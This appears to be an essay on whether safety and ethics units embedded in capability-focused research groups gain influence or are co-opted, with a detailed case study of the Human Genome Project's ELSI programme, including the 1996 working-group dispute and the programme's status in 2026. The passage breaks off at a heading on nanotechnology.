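# Safety research units inside capability-focused academic groups: influence and co-optation

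## What embedding is and how to tell influence from co-optation

Many research groups that try to make a technology more powerful also employ people to study its dangers. The Human Genome Project spent part of its budget on ethics from around 1990. Nanotechnology and synthetic biology programmes later brought social scientists and ethicists into laboratories and research centres, and some university machine learning departments now have AI safety groups. Supporters think this makes scientists more cautious when they make decisions, while critics think it lets a laboratory quiet the people most likely to oppose it by employing them.

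An invented case shows why influence is hard to tell from co-optation. The director of a university machine learning laboratory uses his grant to pay a researcher to study how people could misuse the laboratory's models. She advises him not to release the weights of the newest model, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy of it. He decides whether to take her advice and whether to renew her contract. The release then slips by four months. She may have caused the delay, or the laboratory may have been running late anyway and the director may have put her memo in his annual report to show the funder that he takes risk seriously. Someone who saw only the organisation chart and the release date could not tell which had happened.

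*Capability research* is research that mainly aims to make a technology able to do more. A *host group* is a laboratory, centre or programme that pursues capability research and also houses a safety or ethics unit. A *safety unit* is a person or team whose job is to study risks, ethics or social effects. In the example, the laboratory is the host group and the researcher is the safety unit. *Embedding* means placing the unit inside the host, so that the two share premises, money, staff or management. Sharing one of these is enough, and a unit that shares more of them is more embedded.

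The unit has *influence* if the host makes a decision it would not have made without the unit. *Co-optation* means that an organisation absorbs a possible critic in a way that protects the organisation's course instead of changing it.

### Five arrangements

The forms of embedding differ most in who holds the money and who can end the appointment. The table gives the usual pattern for each, though individual cases depart from it.

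| Arrangement | Who pays | Who appoints | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget set-aside: the funder keeps a fixed share of a research budget for work on the research's risks or consequences | The funder, from the same budget as the science | Agency officials run the programme and choose which scholars get grants | The agency can decline to renew a grant; a laboratory head has no say |
| Research thrust within a centre: ethics is one of the centre's official lines of work | The centre, from its main grant | The centre's leadership, often with the funder's approval | The centre's leadership can remove the head of the thrust, though not from a university post |
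| Resident scholar: a social scientist or philosopher spends weeks or months in a laboratory | Usually a separate grant to the scholar's own institution | The scholar's project leader, with the laboratory head's consent | The laboratory head can end the visit but not the salary |
| Requirement attached to money or prizes: applicants must address ethics to qualify | The applicants, in time and sometimes in money | The research team picks who does the work | The team can reassign its member; the funder or prize organiser can refuse the award |
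| Alignment group within a machine learning department | Outside grants for most staff, the university for the professor | The department hires the professor, who picks students and staff | Tenure protects a senior professor; students and staff depend on the professor and the grants |

The genome project's set-aside paid for a programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), and the abbreviation became the name of a field. *Human practices* in synthetic biology meant work on ethics, security and society alongside the engineering, and SynBERC, an American research centre, made it an official research area. *Alignment research* is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

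Resident scholars mostly work under the heading of *socio-technical integration*, which means bringing social and ethical questions into technical decisions during the research. *Mapping the Integrative Field* (Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2015) surveys the versions that rely on close collaboration. It describes a shift in funding from ethics research that ran in parallel with the science, as in the genome project, to work that bears directly on technical practice. Under its definition, integration succeeds only if it demonstrably changes what the technical experts do.

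Formal power to dismiss a safety researcher can be a misleading guide to her independence. If the laboratory head asks a resident scholar to leave, she keeps her salary but loses the access that made her project possible, and perhaps the project too. A tenured professor in a machine learning department can annoy every colleague and keep her job, but her doctoral students have to be more careful, since those colleagues may sit on their committees and write their references. When a funder requires grant applicants to write about risks, nobody has a safety job to lose, but the people describing the risks are the ones who want the grant.

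### Selznick's account of co-optation

The classic account of co-optation is the sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). It studies the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that controlled river land, electricity and fertiliser across several American states and had to work among local institutions that could block it. Selznick defined co-optation as the process of "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" of an organisation to avert threats to its stability or existence (quoted in Betz, *Philip Selznick*, 1964).

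Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation by the need each meets. In *formal co-optation*, an organisation needs legitimacy, or a way to reach the public it administers, so it gives outsiders visible positions but keeps the real authority. In *informal co-optation*, it responds to pressure from particular centres of power by sharing real power with them. A safety researcher with a title and a page on the laboratory's website, but no say over projects, fits the formal pattern. To fit the informal pattern, she would need something the director cannot do without, such as the confidence of his main funder.

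Absorption can therefore change the host organisation as well as the newcomers. The Tennessee Valley Authority took in the region's agricultural interests to protect itself, and Betz notes that this deflected the agency's goals. *New Organizational Leadership*, a later study of how states and international organisations bring in private bodies and campaign groups, found that leadership sometimes passed to the newcomers and sometimes stayed where it was. The outcome varied dramatically between cases in finance and the environment.

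This might encourage a safety unit that hopes to change its host from within, but the evidence on who benefits is less encouraging. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* analysed performance data from 500 public organisations over five years and concluded that partners in an organisation's network can bias its actions toward its more advantaged clients. Outsiders can therefore influence an organisation, but the benefit here went to people who already had advantages, and safety units seldom start with many.

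Selznick also studied the problem from the newcomer's side, in a book on how Communist parties placed small disciplined groups inside larger organisations. According to Betz, a group that kept apart stayed pure but influenced no one, while one that joined in risked being absorbed. Its members might come to put the target organisation's interests above those of the party that sent them. Any researcher who joins a capability laboratory in order to steer it faces the same dilemma, though without the conspiracy.

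Political scientists have since described co-optation as a bargain. *Trading privileges for support* (Kruck and Zangl, 2019) defines it as a trade between unequal parties in which the stronger grants privileges, the weaker gives support, and some of the hierarchy between them survives. Privileges can be procedural, meaning a greater voice in decisions, or substantive. When the Chinese Communist Party admitted private entrepreneurs in 2002, the entrepreneurs gained a better chance to make their economic interests heard, and the party gained their loyalty. Support can be a specific service or a general willingness to stand by the institution. In a laboratory, the privileges might be a salary, a desk and a seat at the weekly meeting. In return, a safety unit could write the ethics pages of a grant renewal or speak well of the host.

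Kruck and Zangl hold that co-optation requires a fundamental challenge to the existing order, so a host has little reason to co-opt anyone when it faces no outside pressure, or to keep making concessions once its critics have gone quiet. In their account, the co-opted party also usually gains some authority, so a unit can be useful to its host as protection and still occasionally get its way.

Other writers use "co-optation" more narrowly, for absorption that gives the absorbed group nothing. Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, define co-opting as using apparently cooperative practices to absorb contenders without giving them new advantages, after which the contenders lose their credibility as independent actors. *Repertoires*, a work on responses to social movements, classes inclusion as co-optation when it comes with control rather than autonomy. The narrow sense is more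 useful for safety units, so Selznick's informal co-optation, where the newcomer redirects the organisation, counts here as influence.

### The case for embedding and the case against

Access is the most common reason for embedding. Researchers make many of the decisions that affect risk in places outsiders never see, such as group meetings and hallway conversations about the next project. Only someone who is present can object at that point. The argument also assumes that a person in the room can speak up and be heard, which a desk in the laboratory does not guarantee.

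Timing also favors embedding, because a group can easily drop an idea before it has hired students and bought equipment but cannot take back a published method. Fisher and colleagues describe integration as "midstream" work, done while the research is still under way. But some dangers become clear only once the technology works, so an adviser who arrives early may have little definite to say.

Defenders also argue that daily contact improves technical understanding. It corrects critics' misreadings of the science, which would otherwise make them easy to dismiss. It may also correct the scientists. According to Fisher and colleagues, most calls for integration rest on the view that specialisation leaves experts with blind spots. These benefits are supposed to depend on trust, because scientists tell a colleague things they would not tell an inspector, but it is unclear whether that trust survives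 the colleague's first serious objection.

Staying outside also carries a risk of marginalisation. *Repertoires* uses this term for critics whom the authorities exclude but leave alone. These critics can speak freely but may have no influence.

The case against embedding begins with the unit's dependence on its host. People tend to avoid acts that endanger their income and standing. The host controls some of both, so the unit will criticise the host's main line of work less than the evidence warrants. Outside funding reduces the host's control over income but not over standing. Selznick remarked, in a passage that Betz quotes, that people who defy remote enemies while enjoying their friends' sympathy are less brave than they think, because conformity is relative to one's own surroundings. For an embedded researcher those surroundings are the laboratory, so she risks much more by criticising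 a colleague there than by criticising a distant company.

The dependence can be mutual, which gives each side a reason to avoid a break. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) compares the movement for ethics in technology with the twentieth-century human rights movement. Both movements relied on powerful sponsors to remain politically relevant, and the sponsors used the movements' ideals to support their own claims to legitimacy.

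Selection requires no pressure, because a director who interviews ten candidates for a safety post can hire the one whose views trouble him least. She will be sincere, she will publish what she believes, and she can truthfully report that nobody pressured her. This is probably the hardest objection to answer, because the usual safeguards, such as separate funding and a right to publish, protect a researcher only after she is hired.

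The last objection is that a safety unit can give its host reputational cover. If funders and regulators take the unit as a sign of care, they may look less closely at the host. If the unit's influence is too small to make up for the lost scrutiny, the public is worse off than it would be with no unit. A related worry is *safetywashing*, presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. In partial reply, Holdo argues in *Power Games* that real cooperation generates legitimacy and co-optation does not, so an elite that needs legitimacy has a reason to cooperate in earnest. This reply works only if outsiders can tell cooperation from co-optation.

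### Four tests

The first test is whether the host changed a decision that it would not have changed for its own benefit. Suppose a visiting ethicist's questions lead a laboratory to replace a toxic solvent with one that is safer and also cheaper. She had influence if nobody would have thought of it without her. But the laboratory would have welcomed the same advice from a consultant, so the change is little evidence of what happens when safety and the host's aims conflict. Fisher and colleagues distinguish programmes that try to alter or even disrupt scientific practice from programmes that help scientific teams reach their own stated goals. The second kind can succeed completely without the host ever making a sacrifice.

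The size of the decision also matters. Selznick distinguished routine administrative decisions from critical ones, which set an organisation's aims and character. Adding a line to a safety checklist is routine, while abandoning a project or withholding a result that would have established the laboratory's reputation is critical.

The next thing to check is who controls the unit's budget, staff and agenda. A unit may control some of these and not others. For example, a resident scholar may bring her own salary while the laboratory head chooses which meetings she attends, which in practice determines what she can study. Independence isn't evidence of influence, since a fully independent unit may have no effect on anyone, but it does give readers more reason to trust the unit when it praises the group or raises no concerns.

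A third test is whether the unit can publish criticism, including criticism that names its host. A record of publishing such criticism is stronger evidence than a written right to do so. A unit may publish none because it wins its arguments in private or because it is afraid to criticize its host. Minutes or dated memos can sometimes show which explanation is right, as can the rules on review before publication, particularly whether the host can only correct factual errors or can also block a paper.

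The final sign is how the host treats the unit when they disagree. Without an open dispute, a co-opted unit and an influential one behave alike. A dispute makes the arrangement harder for the host to maintain, and its response shows how much it valued the unit. The host may change its plan, overrule the unit but leave it intact, or cut its funding and staff. Such disputes are rare, and the parties usually disagree about the reasons for the host's response. A director who ends an appointment will seldom give criticism of the host as the reason, and the true reason may be poor work or an expired grant.

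### The missing comparison

Influence is hard to measure because it is the difference between what the host did and what it would have done without the unit. Nobody can observe what the host would have done. In the invented laboratory, we can document the four-month delay, but not when the release would have happened without the researcher.

Observers can overestimate or underestimate a unit's influence. A unit may take credit for a change that a new regulation or a nervous funder would have forced anyway. Hosts that agree to house a unit may also be more cautious from the start, so a simple comparison with other laboratories overstates the effect of embedding. But a unit can also have influence that no document records, because a director who knows that his safety researcher will object may never propose the riskiest project.

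Researchers can partly close the gap by comparing a laboratory with its own earlier practice or with similar laboratories that have no resident scholar. A better method is to assign scholars at random among willing laboratories. This removes differences due to which laboratories accept a scholar, but the results apply only to willing laboratories. For a single case, an easy method is to have the director write down what he intends to do before he hears the unit's advice.

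Published accounts also add a bias toward successes. A placement that fails early may yield too little material for a paper. A scholar who wants access to another laboratory has reason not to write about the one that ignored her, and a laboratory that refused entry leaves no account. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5 of 20 placements change a decision. If scholars write up 4 of the 5 successes but only 3 of the 15 failures, 4 of the 7 published accounts report a change, so the apparent success rate is 57 percent when the true rate is 25 percent.

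The distortion may not always favor embedding. People are more likely to write about a bitter public quarrel than about two uneventful years, and a unit that won a concession in confidence may have promised not to mention it. The literature probably most lacks dull cases, in which a scholar came, attended the meetings and left, and the laboratory carried on as before. A public register that listed every placement at its start would at least let readers see how many such cases there were.

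## Official records of the Human Genome Project's ethics set-aside

The ethics programme of the Human Genome Project is an early case of embedding. It is well documented because the federal agencies that ran it have published budgets, committee reports and evaluations for more than thirty years. The project mapped and sequenced human DNA from 1990 to 2003. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, shared the work with the Department of Energy, which studied the effects of radiation on living things. The host group was the National Center for Human Genome Research, which ran NIH's part of the project and became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) in 1997. The centre's ethics staff, grantees and advisers were the safety unit. Some of them had much better protection than others, and that decided who survived a dispute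 in 1996.

### A promise at a press conference

James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and first head of NIH's genome effort, promised money for ethics research in the autumn of 1988 while answering a reporter's question at a press conference. According to *Self-Critical Federal Science* (Juengst, 1996), he set aside 3 to 5 percent of the budget on his own authority, which surprised both scientists and the congressional subcommittee that funded NIH. Eric Juengst, a bioethicist, ran NIH's ethics programme from 1990 to 1994, so he knew it well and had reasons to defend it. Planning studies had already listed the ethical problems of genome research, such as discrimination against people with unfavourable test results, but nobody had proposed that the project itself pay for studying them.

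Some of Watson's colleagues thought the ethics set-aside was a waste of money. In 1990 a senior NIH official asked him why he wanted to subsidise the "vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". Watson replied that the public was already worried, and the official asked why he would draw more attention to the issue.

The Department of Energy had not planned to set aside money for ethics. At a Senate hearing in 1989, Senator Al Gore told a department official that doing so would be "a signal of whether you are really taken seriously or not" (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*). Watson warned the department that Congress would "chop your head off" if it did not fund ethics directly (Hanna, 1995, *Society's Choices*). The department committed 3 percent. NIH also began at 3 percent and reached 5 percent in 1991.

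In June 1993 Congress made NIH's promise a legal duty by requiring the genome centre to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on "reviewing and funding proposals" about the project's ethical and legal issues. This wording protected grants but not the advisers who were supposed to turn the grantees' findings into policy. Ten years later Congress also wrote ethical and social research into its nanotechnology law.

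Most of the budget figures below come from Dolan and colleagues, and the last one comes from NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program*, a 2024 poster for grant applicants.

| Fiscal year | ELSI money at NIH | Share of the research grants budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.57 million | about 3 percent |
| 2016 | $18.9 million | at least 5 percent |
| 2018 | $21 million | 5.37 percent |
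| 2020 | about $22 million | 5.12 percent |
| 2021 | $23 million | 5.26 percent |
| 2023 | $23.53 million | at least 5 percent |

The sum grew fifteenfold, without adjusting for inflation, mostly because the science budget grew. Congress set a minimum, and the institute has stayed just above it. This ties the ethics field's income to the success of genomics, so a scholar who persuaded Congress to shrink genome research would also shrink the fund that pays her colleagues. The amounts were small compared with the funding for the science. By 1993 the programme had paid out a little over $10 million, which Juengst notes was what one genome researcher, Eric Lander, received in that year.

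Most of the set-aside goes to university scholars who propose their own projects. Outside reviewers score each application, and then the institute's advisory council reviews it. In fiscal 2023 these projects received $13.8 million, about 60 percent of the set-aside. Only $0.7 million paid for ELSI research embedded in genomics projects, such as a genomic screening project. The funding therefore sits within the host institute, but most of the scholars work outside its laboratories.

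Juengst called the programme an experiment to test the "ELSI hypothesis", which holds that if a science funder also pays for research and public deliberation on the uses of new knowledge, society will make better-informed policies about science. Dolan and colleagues' narrower version is that a set-aside inside the genome project was the best way to produce informed policy for that project. In Juengst's version, the programme could achieve its goal without influencing the genome project at all, since a good law on insurance would count as a success even if no sequencing laboratory changed anything.

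Juengst concedes that Watson's reasoning took the value of genome research for granted, which ruled out grants to study whether the project deserved its funding. George Annas and Sherman Elias, two early grantees, accepted this. They described a workshop on research priorities that did not rate the question of whether the project should proceed at all, and they thought this was proper because the project was the wrong body to fund an independent answer.

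### The dispute of 1996

The two agencies also had a joint working group on ethical, legal and social issues. It began in 1989 as a handful of advisers who planned the grants programme, chaired by the clinical psychologist Nancy Wexler. Members of Congress wanted practical results, and at Watson's urging the group also took on policy work, including a task force on genetic information and health insurance. The group had little institutional security. Hanna describes the members other than Wexler as temporary consultants who served at the pleasure of the genome centre's director, and the agencies paid for the group from their administrative budgets, not the protected grants money.

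Francis Collins, the geneticist who succeeded Watson in 1993, at first built up the group. He wanted it to deliberate and make policy, and he paid for two professional staff from the budget of his own new laboratories. He also brought in clinicians, lay representatives and genome scientists. In 1995 the members elected Lori Andrews, a law professor, to replace Wexler.

Early in 1996 Collins vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned in February, saying the centre had interfered with the group's budget and position statements. She also said Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without a nomination or a vote. Collins denied stopping anyone from expressing an opinion, but said the group needed "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission".

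The sociologist Troy Duster took over temporarily and asked for the group to become independent of the genome centre. At a time when laboratories were learning to diagnose diseases that nobody could treat, he also attacked the division of the money, 95 percent for mapping and sequencing and 5 percent for the social consequences, and suggested a 50:50 split.

On 30 April Collins and Ari Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's side of the project, appointed an outside committee to evaluate the working group. They instructed the committee not to assume that the current structure was the best one, and to treat planning for the future as more important than reviewing the past. An official of the genome centre served as the committee's secretary, though the members did the interviewing and drafting themselves.

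The Joint NIH/DOE Committee reported in December 1996 that the working group's task was so broad that participants were confused about the group's purpose, and that the group had given less advice on the grants than it could have. The committee also recorded "serious concerns" about the group's lack of resources and independence, and about centre staff who did not share essential information. It noted strong differences of opinion about whether the staff had told the group enough about the grants, and declined to settle them. Its report mentions neither the anthology nor Andrews's resignation.

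The committee argued mainly that the genome centre, which existed to map and sequence DNA, was a poor place from which to make national policy on health insurance, employment or medical records. The working group's task force on genetic testing was formally a subcommittee of a subcommittee of an advisory council, which made it hard for other agencies to work with. The committee proposed that a small group inside the centre oversee the grants, that NIH coordinate ethics across its institutes, and that a new committee under the Secretary of Health and Human Services handle policy. The remaining members of the working group resigned in expectation of the change, and by 1997 the group no longer existed.

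Dolan and colleagues offer two readings. In one, Collins ordered the evaluation to get rid of a body that could set its own agenda. The institute's later advisory groups had narrower work, mainly analysing the grants and suggesting priorities. In the other, the policy work moved to places better suited to it. Collins created an NIH-wide bioethics committee in July 1997, and the health secretary chartered an advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998. A successor with a wider remit lasted until 2011.

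The timing favours the first reading, since Collins and Patrinos appointed the committee less than three months after Andrews resigned. But in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who directed the ELSI programme from the 1990s, describe the evaluation as part of routine five-year planning, and the committee's instructions do refer to the next five years. The committee's membership also makes a simple purge less likely, because one member, the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner, had used ELSI money to study how the genome project set its own priorities. The committee also recommended a higher-ranking policy body with its own budget and staff, which would be odd if its purpose was to silence policy advice.

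Whatever Collins intended, the host institution no longer had a critic with its own agenda close to the director. The new bodies advised the government on genetics in general, and Dolan and colleagues consider few of them truly independent of NIH's priorities. The grants continued undisturbed because Congress had protected them by law, whereas the working group had existed only as long as the agencies wanted it.

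### The evaluations of 2000 and 2005

The institute's first new advisory group, the ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group, examined the grants from 1997 and reported in February 2000. By the end of fiscal 1999 NHGRI had spent more than $58 million on ELSI and the Department of Energy $18.2 million. The reviewers praised widely cited publications, two research consortia and a draft genetic privacy act. They also found that some scientists "remain indifferent or even hostile to ELSI research". Nearly ten years of shared funding had not won those scientists over, which suggests that working near each other is not enough to produce trust.

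The reviewers also found very few legal, philosophical, theological, sociological or economic analyses in the portfolio, and thought the form of the standard NIH research grant might be one cause. Juengst had described the same problem from the inside. Scholars in the humanities often write books, which NIH scientists found quaint to fund, and their methods are hard to fit into a grant application. Dolan and colleagues suggest that the institute, which wants doctors and patients to adopt genomics, may also give low priority to work that does nothing to bring this about. The grant form and these priorities could have discouraged scholars from writing critical proposals, without anyone rejecting a proposal for its conclusions.

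The reviewers asked for closer collaboration between genome scientists and ELSI researchers, more than one staff member at the Department of Energy, and a new joint planning group. The group was never formed, and the department later closed its programme.

A successor group, the ELSI Research Advisors, named three "persistent challenges" in 2005: ELSI was still not well integrated with genome research, its findings seldom became products that policymakers could use, and its researchers were not diverse enough in discipline or background. The advisers wrote that a grants programme inside the government was "statutorily not capable" of presenting policy recommendations effectively to the country or to Congress. A House committee had made much the same complaint in 1992. Partly to meet this criticism, the institute had by 2005 funded its first Centers of Excellence in ELSI Research, university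 teams responsible for translating their research into policy.

Both evaluations came from groups that the agencies had set up, which makes their criticisms fairly credible and their praise less so. The groups counted the money and judged the portfolio, but neither compared the genome project with a similar project that had no ethics programme. A comparison project of that size would have been hard to find in the 1990s.

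### Credited outcomes and the science itself

NHGRI's 2024 poster credits ELSI scholarship with three public effects. Work on discrimination "contributed momentum" to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how insurers and employers use genetic information. Research on privacy helped shape NIH's rules for sharing genomic data. Studies of how patents limit research and testing informed the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling that nobody can patent naturally occurring genes. According to Dolan and colleagues, ELSI findings went into a report by the health secretary's genetics committee, which became part of the evidence in the case against Myriad Genetics, a company that held gene patents. The committee was one of the bodies that took over policy work after 1996, so this example gives some support to the more charitable interpretation of that year's events.

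"Contributed momentum" is a suitably modest phrase, because many groups wanted a law against genetic discrimination and Congress took until 2008 to pass one, so it is impossible to say how much credit ELSI deserves. An earlier episode shows how uncertain such judgements are. In 1991 the working group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, to protect people from discrimination based on their genes. Hanna noted that the commission adopted none of the group's recommendations, and an evaluation that ended in 1993 would have recorded a failure. But by April 1995, after what Juengst describes as three years of argument and negotiation set off by the group's inquiry, the commission accepted that disability law covered genetic tests before employment.

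These effects fell on insurers, employers, patent holders and, for data sharing, researchers in general. Evidence that ELSI changed the host's own research is weaker and comes mostly from people who ran the programme. In *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The ELSI Experiment*, Jean McEwen told Benowitz (2014) that ELSI had made its "greatest mark" on how scientists conduct genomics research.

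The clearest example concerns whose DNA the project sequenced. Scientists had assumed that the first human sequence would combine DNA from many people, but in 1995 it emerged that most of the material came from one person. According to Boyer and McEwen, the scientists at first saw little problem, because they had removed the donor's name. ELSI researchers objected that someone might still identify the donor, and that the sequence could then expose the donor and their relatives to discrimination. They also thought one person's DNA was a poor fit for a sequence meant to represent humanity. Staff of both agencies then worked with scientists to recruit new donors and obtain proper consent.

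On 19 August 1996 Collins and Patrinos issued guidance that called for multiple donors, decisions free of pressure and protection of donors' privacy, according to Human Genome News' *DOE, NCHGR Issue Human Subject Guidelines* (1996). The National Research Council's *Handling Genetic Data in the Laboratory* (1998) describes a realisation that summer that threatened to halt sequencing just as laboratories were starting in earnest. The episode came about six years after the project began, and Boyer and McEwen call it the first time the programme's bioethics expertise contributed directly to the project's daily work. When the guidance came out, the evaluation committee that Collins and Patrinos had appointed was still working on the future of the working group.

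This is good but not conclusive evidence of influence. The scientists were inclined to carry on, and the remedy arguably slowed them down. But federal rules on human research subjects already applied, and *NCHGR-DOE Guidance on Human Subjects Issues in Large-Scale DNA Sequencing* describes itself as a supplement to them. A university review board or an agency lawyer might have raised the same objection later, perhaps after more sequencing had made the problem harder to fix.

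The dispute over stored tissue lasted longer. Researchers had treated samples without names as free to reuse. ELSI researchers questioned this, and a meeting in 1994 was, according to Boyer and McEwen, "sometimes explosive". Under recommendations published in 1995, scientists were to return to donors for new consent or obtain a waiver. Many scientists complained of cost and delay, but the recommendations eventually became the basis of common practice, and researchers now usually ask for consent to future use when they collect a sample. Boyer and McEwen attribute much of the change in attitudes to the growing ease of identifying people from DNA, which would have put pressure on the old practice even without an ethics programme.

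The programme was most involved in the International HapMap Project, which began around 2001 and catalogued genetic variation among several populations. ELSI researchers advised on which populations to include and how to name them. They also insisted that the project consult each community before collecting samples there, as well as getting individual consent. Consultation slowed the work and frustrated some scientists, but it also helped protect the project from accusations that it exploited the communities it studied.

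Juengst's favourite success began outside the official agenda. At a 1991 conference, scientists and patients asked how researchers should treat families in studies searching for disease genes. Their questions led to new federal guidance for research review boards in 1993, and some leading institutions tightened their own rules after hearing rumours that the guidance was coming. Juengst also credits ELSI with slowing the Human Genome Diversity Project, a proposal to collect DNA from five hundred isolated indigenous populations. A historian with ELSI funding correctly predicted that people in poorer countries would object, and by the mid-1990s both NIH and the Department of Energy had declined to back the project. But the agencies were rejecting an outside proposal, which was much easier than stopping their own project.

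In all these cases, ELSI affected the terms on which scientists obtained and used DNA. This constrained research and benefited patients and donors, but it did not change the genome project's main aim or its claim to public money.

### The critics and Juengst's replies

According to Andrews, Watson told a genetics policy meeting that he had wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done", led by Shirley Temple Black, the former child film star, and that if the group did do something, he wanted it to get it wrong. The remark would settle the question of his motive if it were reliable, but Andrews was a party to the 1996 dispute, and Watson may have been joking. His conduct suggests that he wanted an active group. Hanna reports that he wanted Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist and sceptic about the genome project, in the working group, pressed the group to seek money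 for pilot studies of cystic fibrosis testing, and suggested that ethics spending could rise to 10 percent.

A milder version of the charge is that the set-aside was an "unavoidable political tax", needed to get the science funded. Hanna attributes the phrase to a conversation with Juengst, who was describing what some observers thought. This may well be accurate about motives, but it is weak evidence about effects, since grudgingly funded grants can still produce good research, and after 1993 no director could stop paying.

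Other critics thought the money would buy off people who might otherwise oppose the project. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, announced that it would not seek ELSI funds, to keep its views independent. Juengst first replied that everybody has some bias. Gratitude may sway scholars who receive grants, disappointment may sway those whose applications fail, and pride may sway those who refuse to apply. He suggested watching for systematic differences of opinion between funded and unfunded scholars. That test would be useful, but it could miss the selection problem, since scholars hostile to genomics may never apply.

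He also relied on the way NIH awards grants, in which outside experts judge the proposals and scholars choose their own questions and publish what they find. By his account, the one serious case of political interference was the cancellation of a conference that reviewers had approved, which caused a national controversy and ended with the grant restored. One geneticist called ELSI the only federal science programme he had seen "that feeds the dogs that bite it", and some grantees did criticise the project. Dorothy Nelkin criticised the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work, and the historian Lily Kay criticised the ideas behind it.

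This defence is fairly convincing for grantees, but it does not apply to advisers. No outside reviewers protected the working group from Collins when he vetoed the anthology.

Hanna criticised the programme on different grounds, calling it a "missed opportunity" because nobody had the authority or a clear route to carry its findings into policy. Professors published in journals that few policymakers read. The working group had a tiny staff, and its members were too alike to represent the public. By the time the insurance task force reported, the industry had already formed a position. She also found that the group never directly examined the genome project's effect on science itself. Only one grant did, a $100,000 award in 1992 to study ties between universities and companies in genetics. Meanwhile, a dispute over gene patents and conflicts of interest at the centre contributed to Watson's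 resignation.

Juengst answered that the programme should not try to be a commission. He called it an "un-commission", a lasting network of scholars, clinicians and patient groups who follow genetics closely and take their findings to whoever can use them, whether a professional society, a regulator or a newspaper. He argued that commissions come and go and depend on politicians, while grantees can follow a problem for years and take up questions that nobody put on the agenda. He also pointed out that most critics of the programme's lack of a policy route were campaigning for a new national bioethics commission, and so had a reason to find fault with the existing programme.

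He was mostly right about durability. In the same essay, finished before Andrews resigned, he warned that it was a mistake to remake the working group as a deliberative commission. The group was gone within about a year, while the grants have lasted more than thirty-five years. But his model leaves influence on the host to luck, because a grantee has to happen to study the host's practices and an official has to choose to listen. His best examples began with questions that the genome centre had not thought to ask.

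### The programme in 2026

The programme still has its grants, though NHGRI, the institute that houses it, has lost staff. The Genomics and Society Working Group has advised the programme since 2012. According to NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026), the group usually meets every quarter but had met only twice since the previous annual report. At the first meeting, in September 2025, it commented on an analysis of more than 600 awards from the programme's first 35 years.

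Staff also told the advisers that the institute had lost its communications staff, could not revise its website and did not know whether it would keep one. In January 2026 the advisers asked whether NIH would appoint new members to the institute's advisory council, to which they report. They wanted help for trainees to find jobs that did not depend on federal money, and clearer guidance on how research on health disparities could fit the administration's priorities. They also thought it "imperative" for the institute to tell researchers that it still valued ELSI research and had money for it, which suggests that researchers were not confident of this.

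On 18 May, the day of that report, the institute also put a renewal of its main ELSI grants before the council. NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026) proposes only minor changes to simplify the language. It keeps four broad areas: the design of genomic research, its use in healthcare, people's norms and beliefs, and the role of institutions. Legal, economic and ethical analysis remains eligible. It also calls for "rigorous and replicable approaches that yield objective findings", a standard that suits a survey better than a philosophical argument. If reviewers apply it strictly, the gaps that the 2000 evaluation found could widen.

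The institute's budget for fiscal 2026 is $663.2 million, and the president has requested $620 million for 2027 (Hutter, 2026, *Director's Update*). A smaller grants budget would reduce the dollar amount of the 5 percent minimum. In August, as acting director, Hutter wrote that studying the impact of genomics on society remained part of the institute's scientific focus (2026, *Inside Extramural*). She also reported fewer calls for proposals on specific topics, a more limited grants staff and greater use of awards that commit several years of money at once. If ELSI grants are funded this way, the same set-aside will start fewer new projects each year, at least at first. NIH has since named Judy Cho, a researcher on inflammatory bowel disease and former member of the institute's council, as the institute's director.

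### The four tests

The programme partly passes the first test, which is whether the host changed a decision against its own interest. The new donors and the HapMap consultations took time that scientists would have preferred to keep. But both changes also protected the host from scandal, and neither changed its main aims.

Control is divided. Congress fixes the minimum set-aside, the institute employs the staff and sets priorities, and most grantees choose their own questions. Grantees pass the test on published criticism, since some have used the host's money to criticise genome research. The working group did worse, because the director vetoed a book it had planned. On the test of open disagreement, the host kept the legally protected part of the unit, but the part that had argued with the director was gone within about a year.

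Official records are good evidence for budgets, legal duties and the dates of decisions, but weaker evidence for motives, because the agencies wrote most of them. NHGRI's *ELSI Planning and Evaluation History* says that the agencies' advisory councils appointed the 1996 committee and that the committee recommended "discontinuing" the working group. The committee's own report says that Collins and Patrinos appointed it, and it recommended that the group "should be restructured". The differences are small, but both make the director look less responsible for the end of the group in NHGRI's version. Minutes and letters from the winter of 1995 to 1996 might explain why Collins vetoed the anthology.

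Grant records also leave out scholars who never applied and projects that scientists quietly dropped. For the new analysis of 600 awards, staff have sorted the projects by topic, population and method. If they publish the full list, outsiders could count how many grantees in 35 years studied the decisions of the institute that funded them.

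## Structured trials of embedding in nanotechnology and other laboratories

Nobody arranged a comparison to find out what the genome project's scientists would have done without an ethics programme. Researchers at Arizona State University later came closer to doing this kind of study. From 2009 they sent social scientists and philosophers into laboratories around the world, ideally for twelve weeks each, with a common method for questioning scientists about their decisions. The laboratories worked on nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at scales of about one to 100 billionths of a metre, and on synthetic biology, neuroscience and other new fields.

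### The nanotechnology law of 2003

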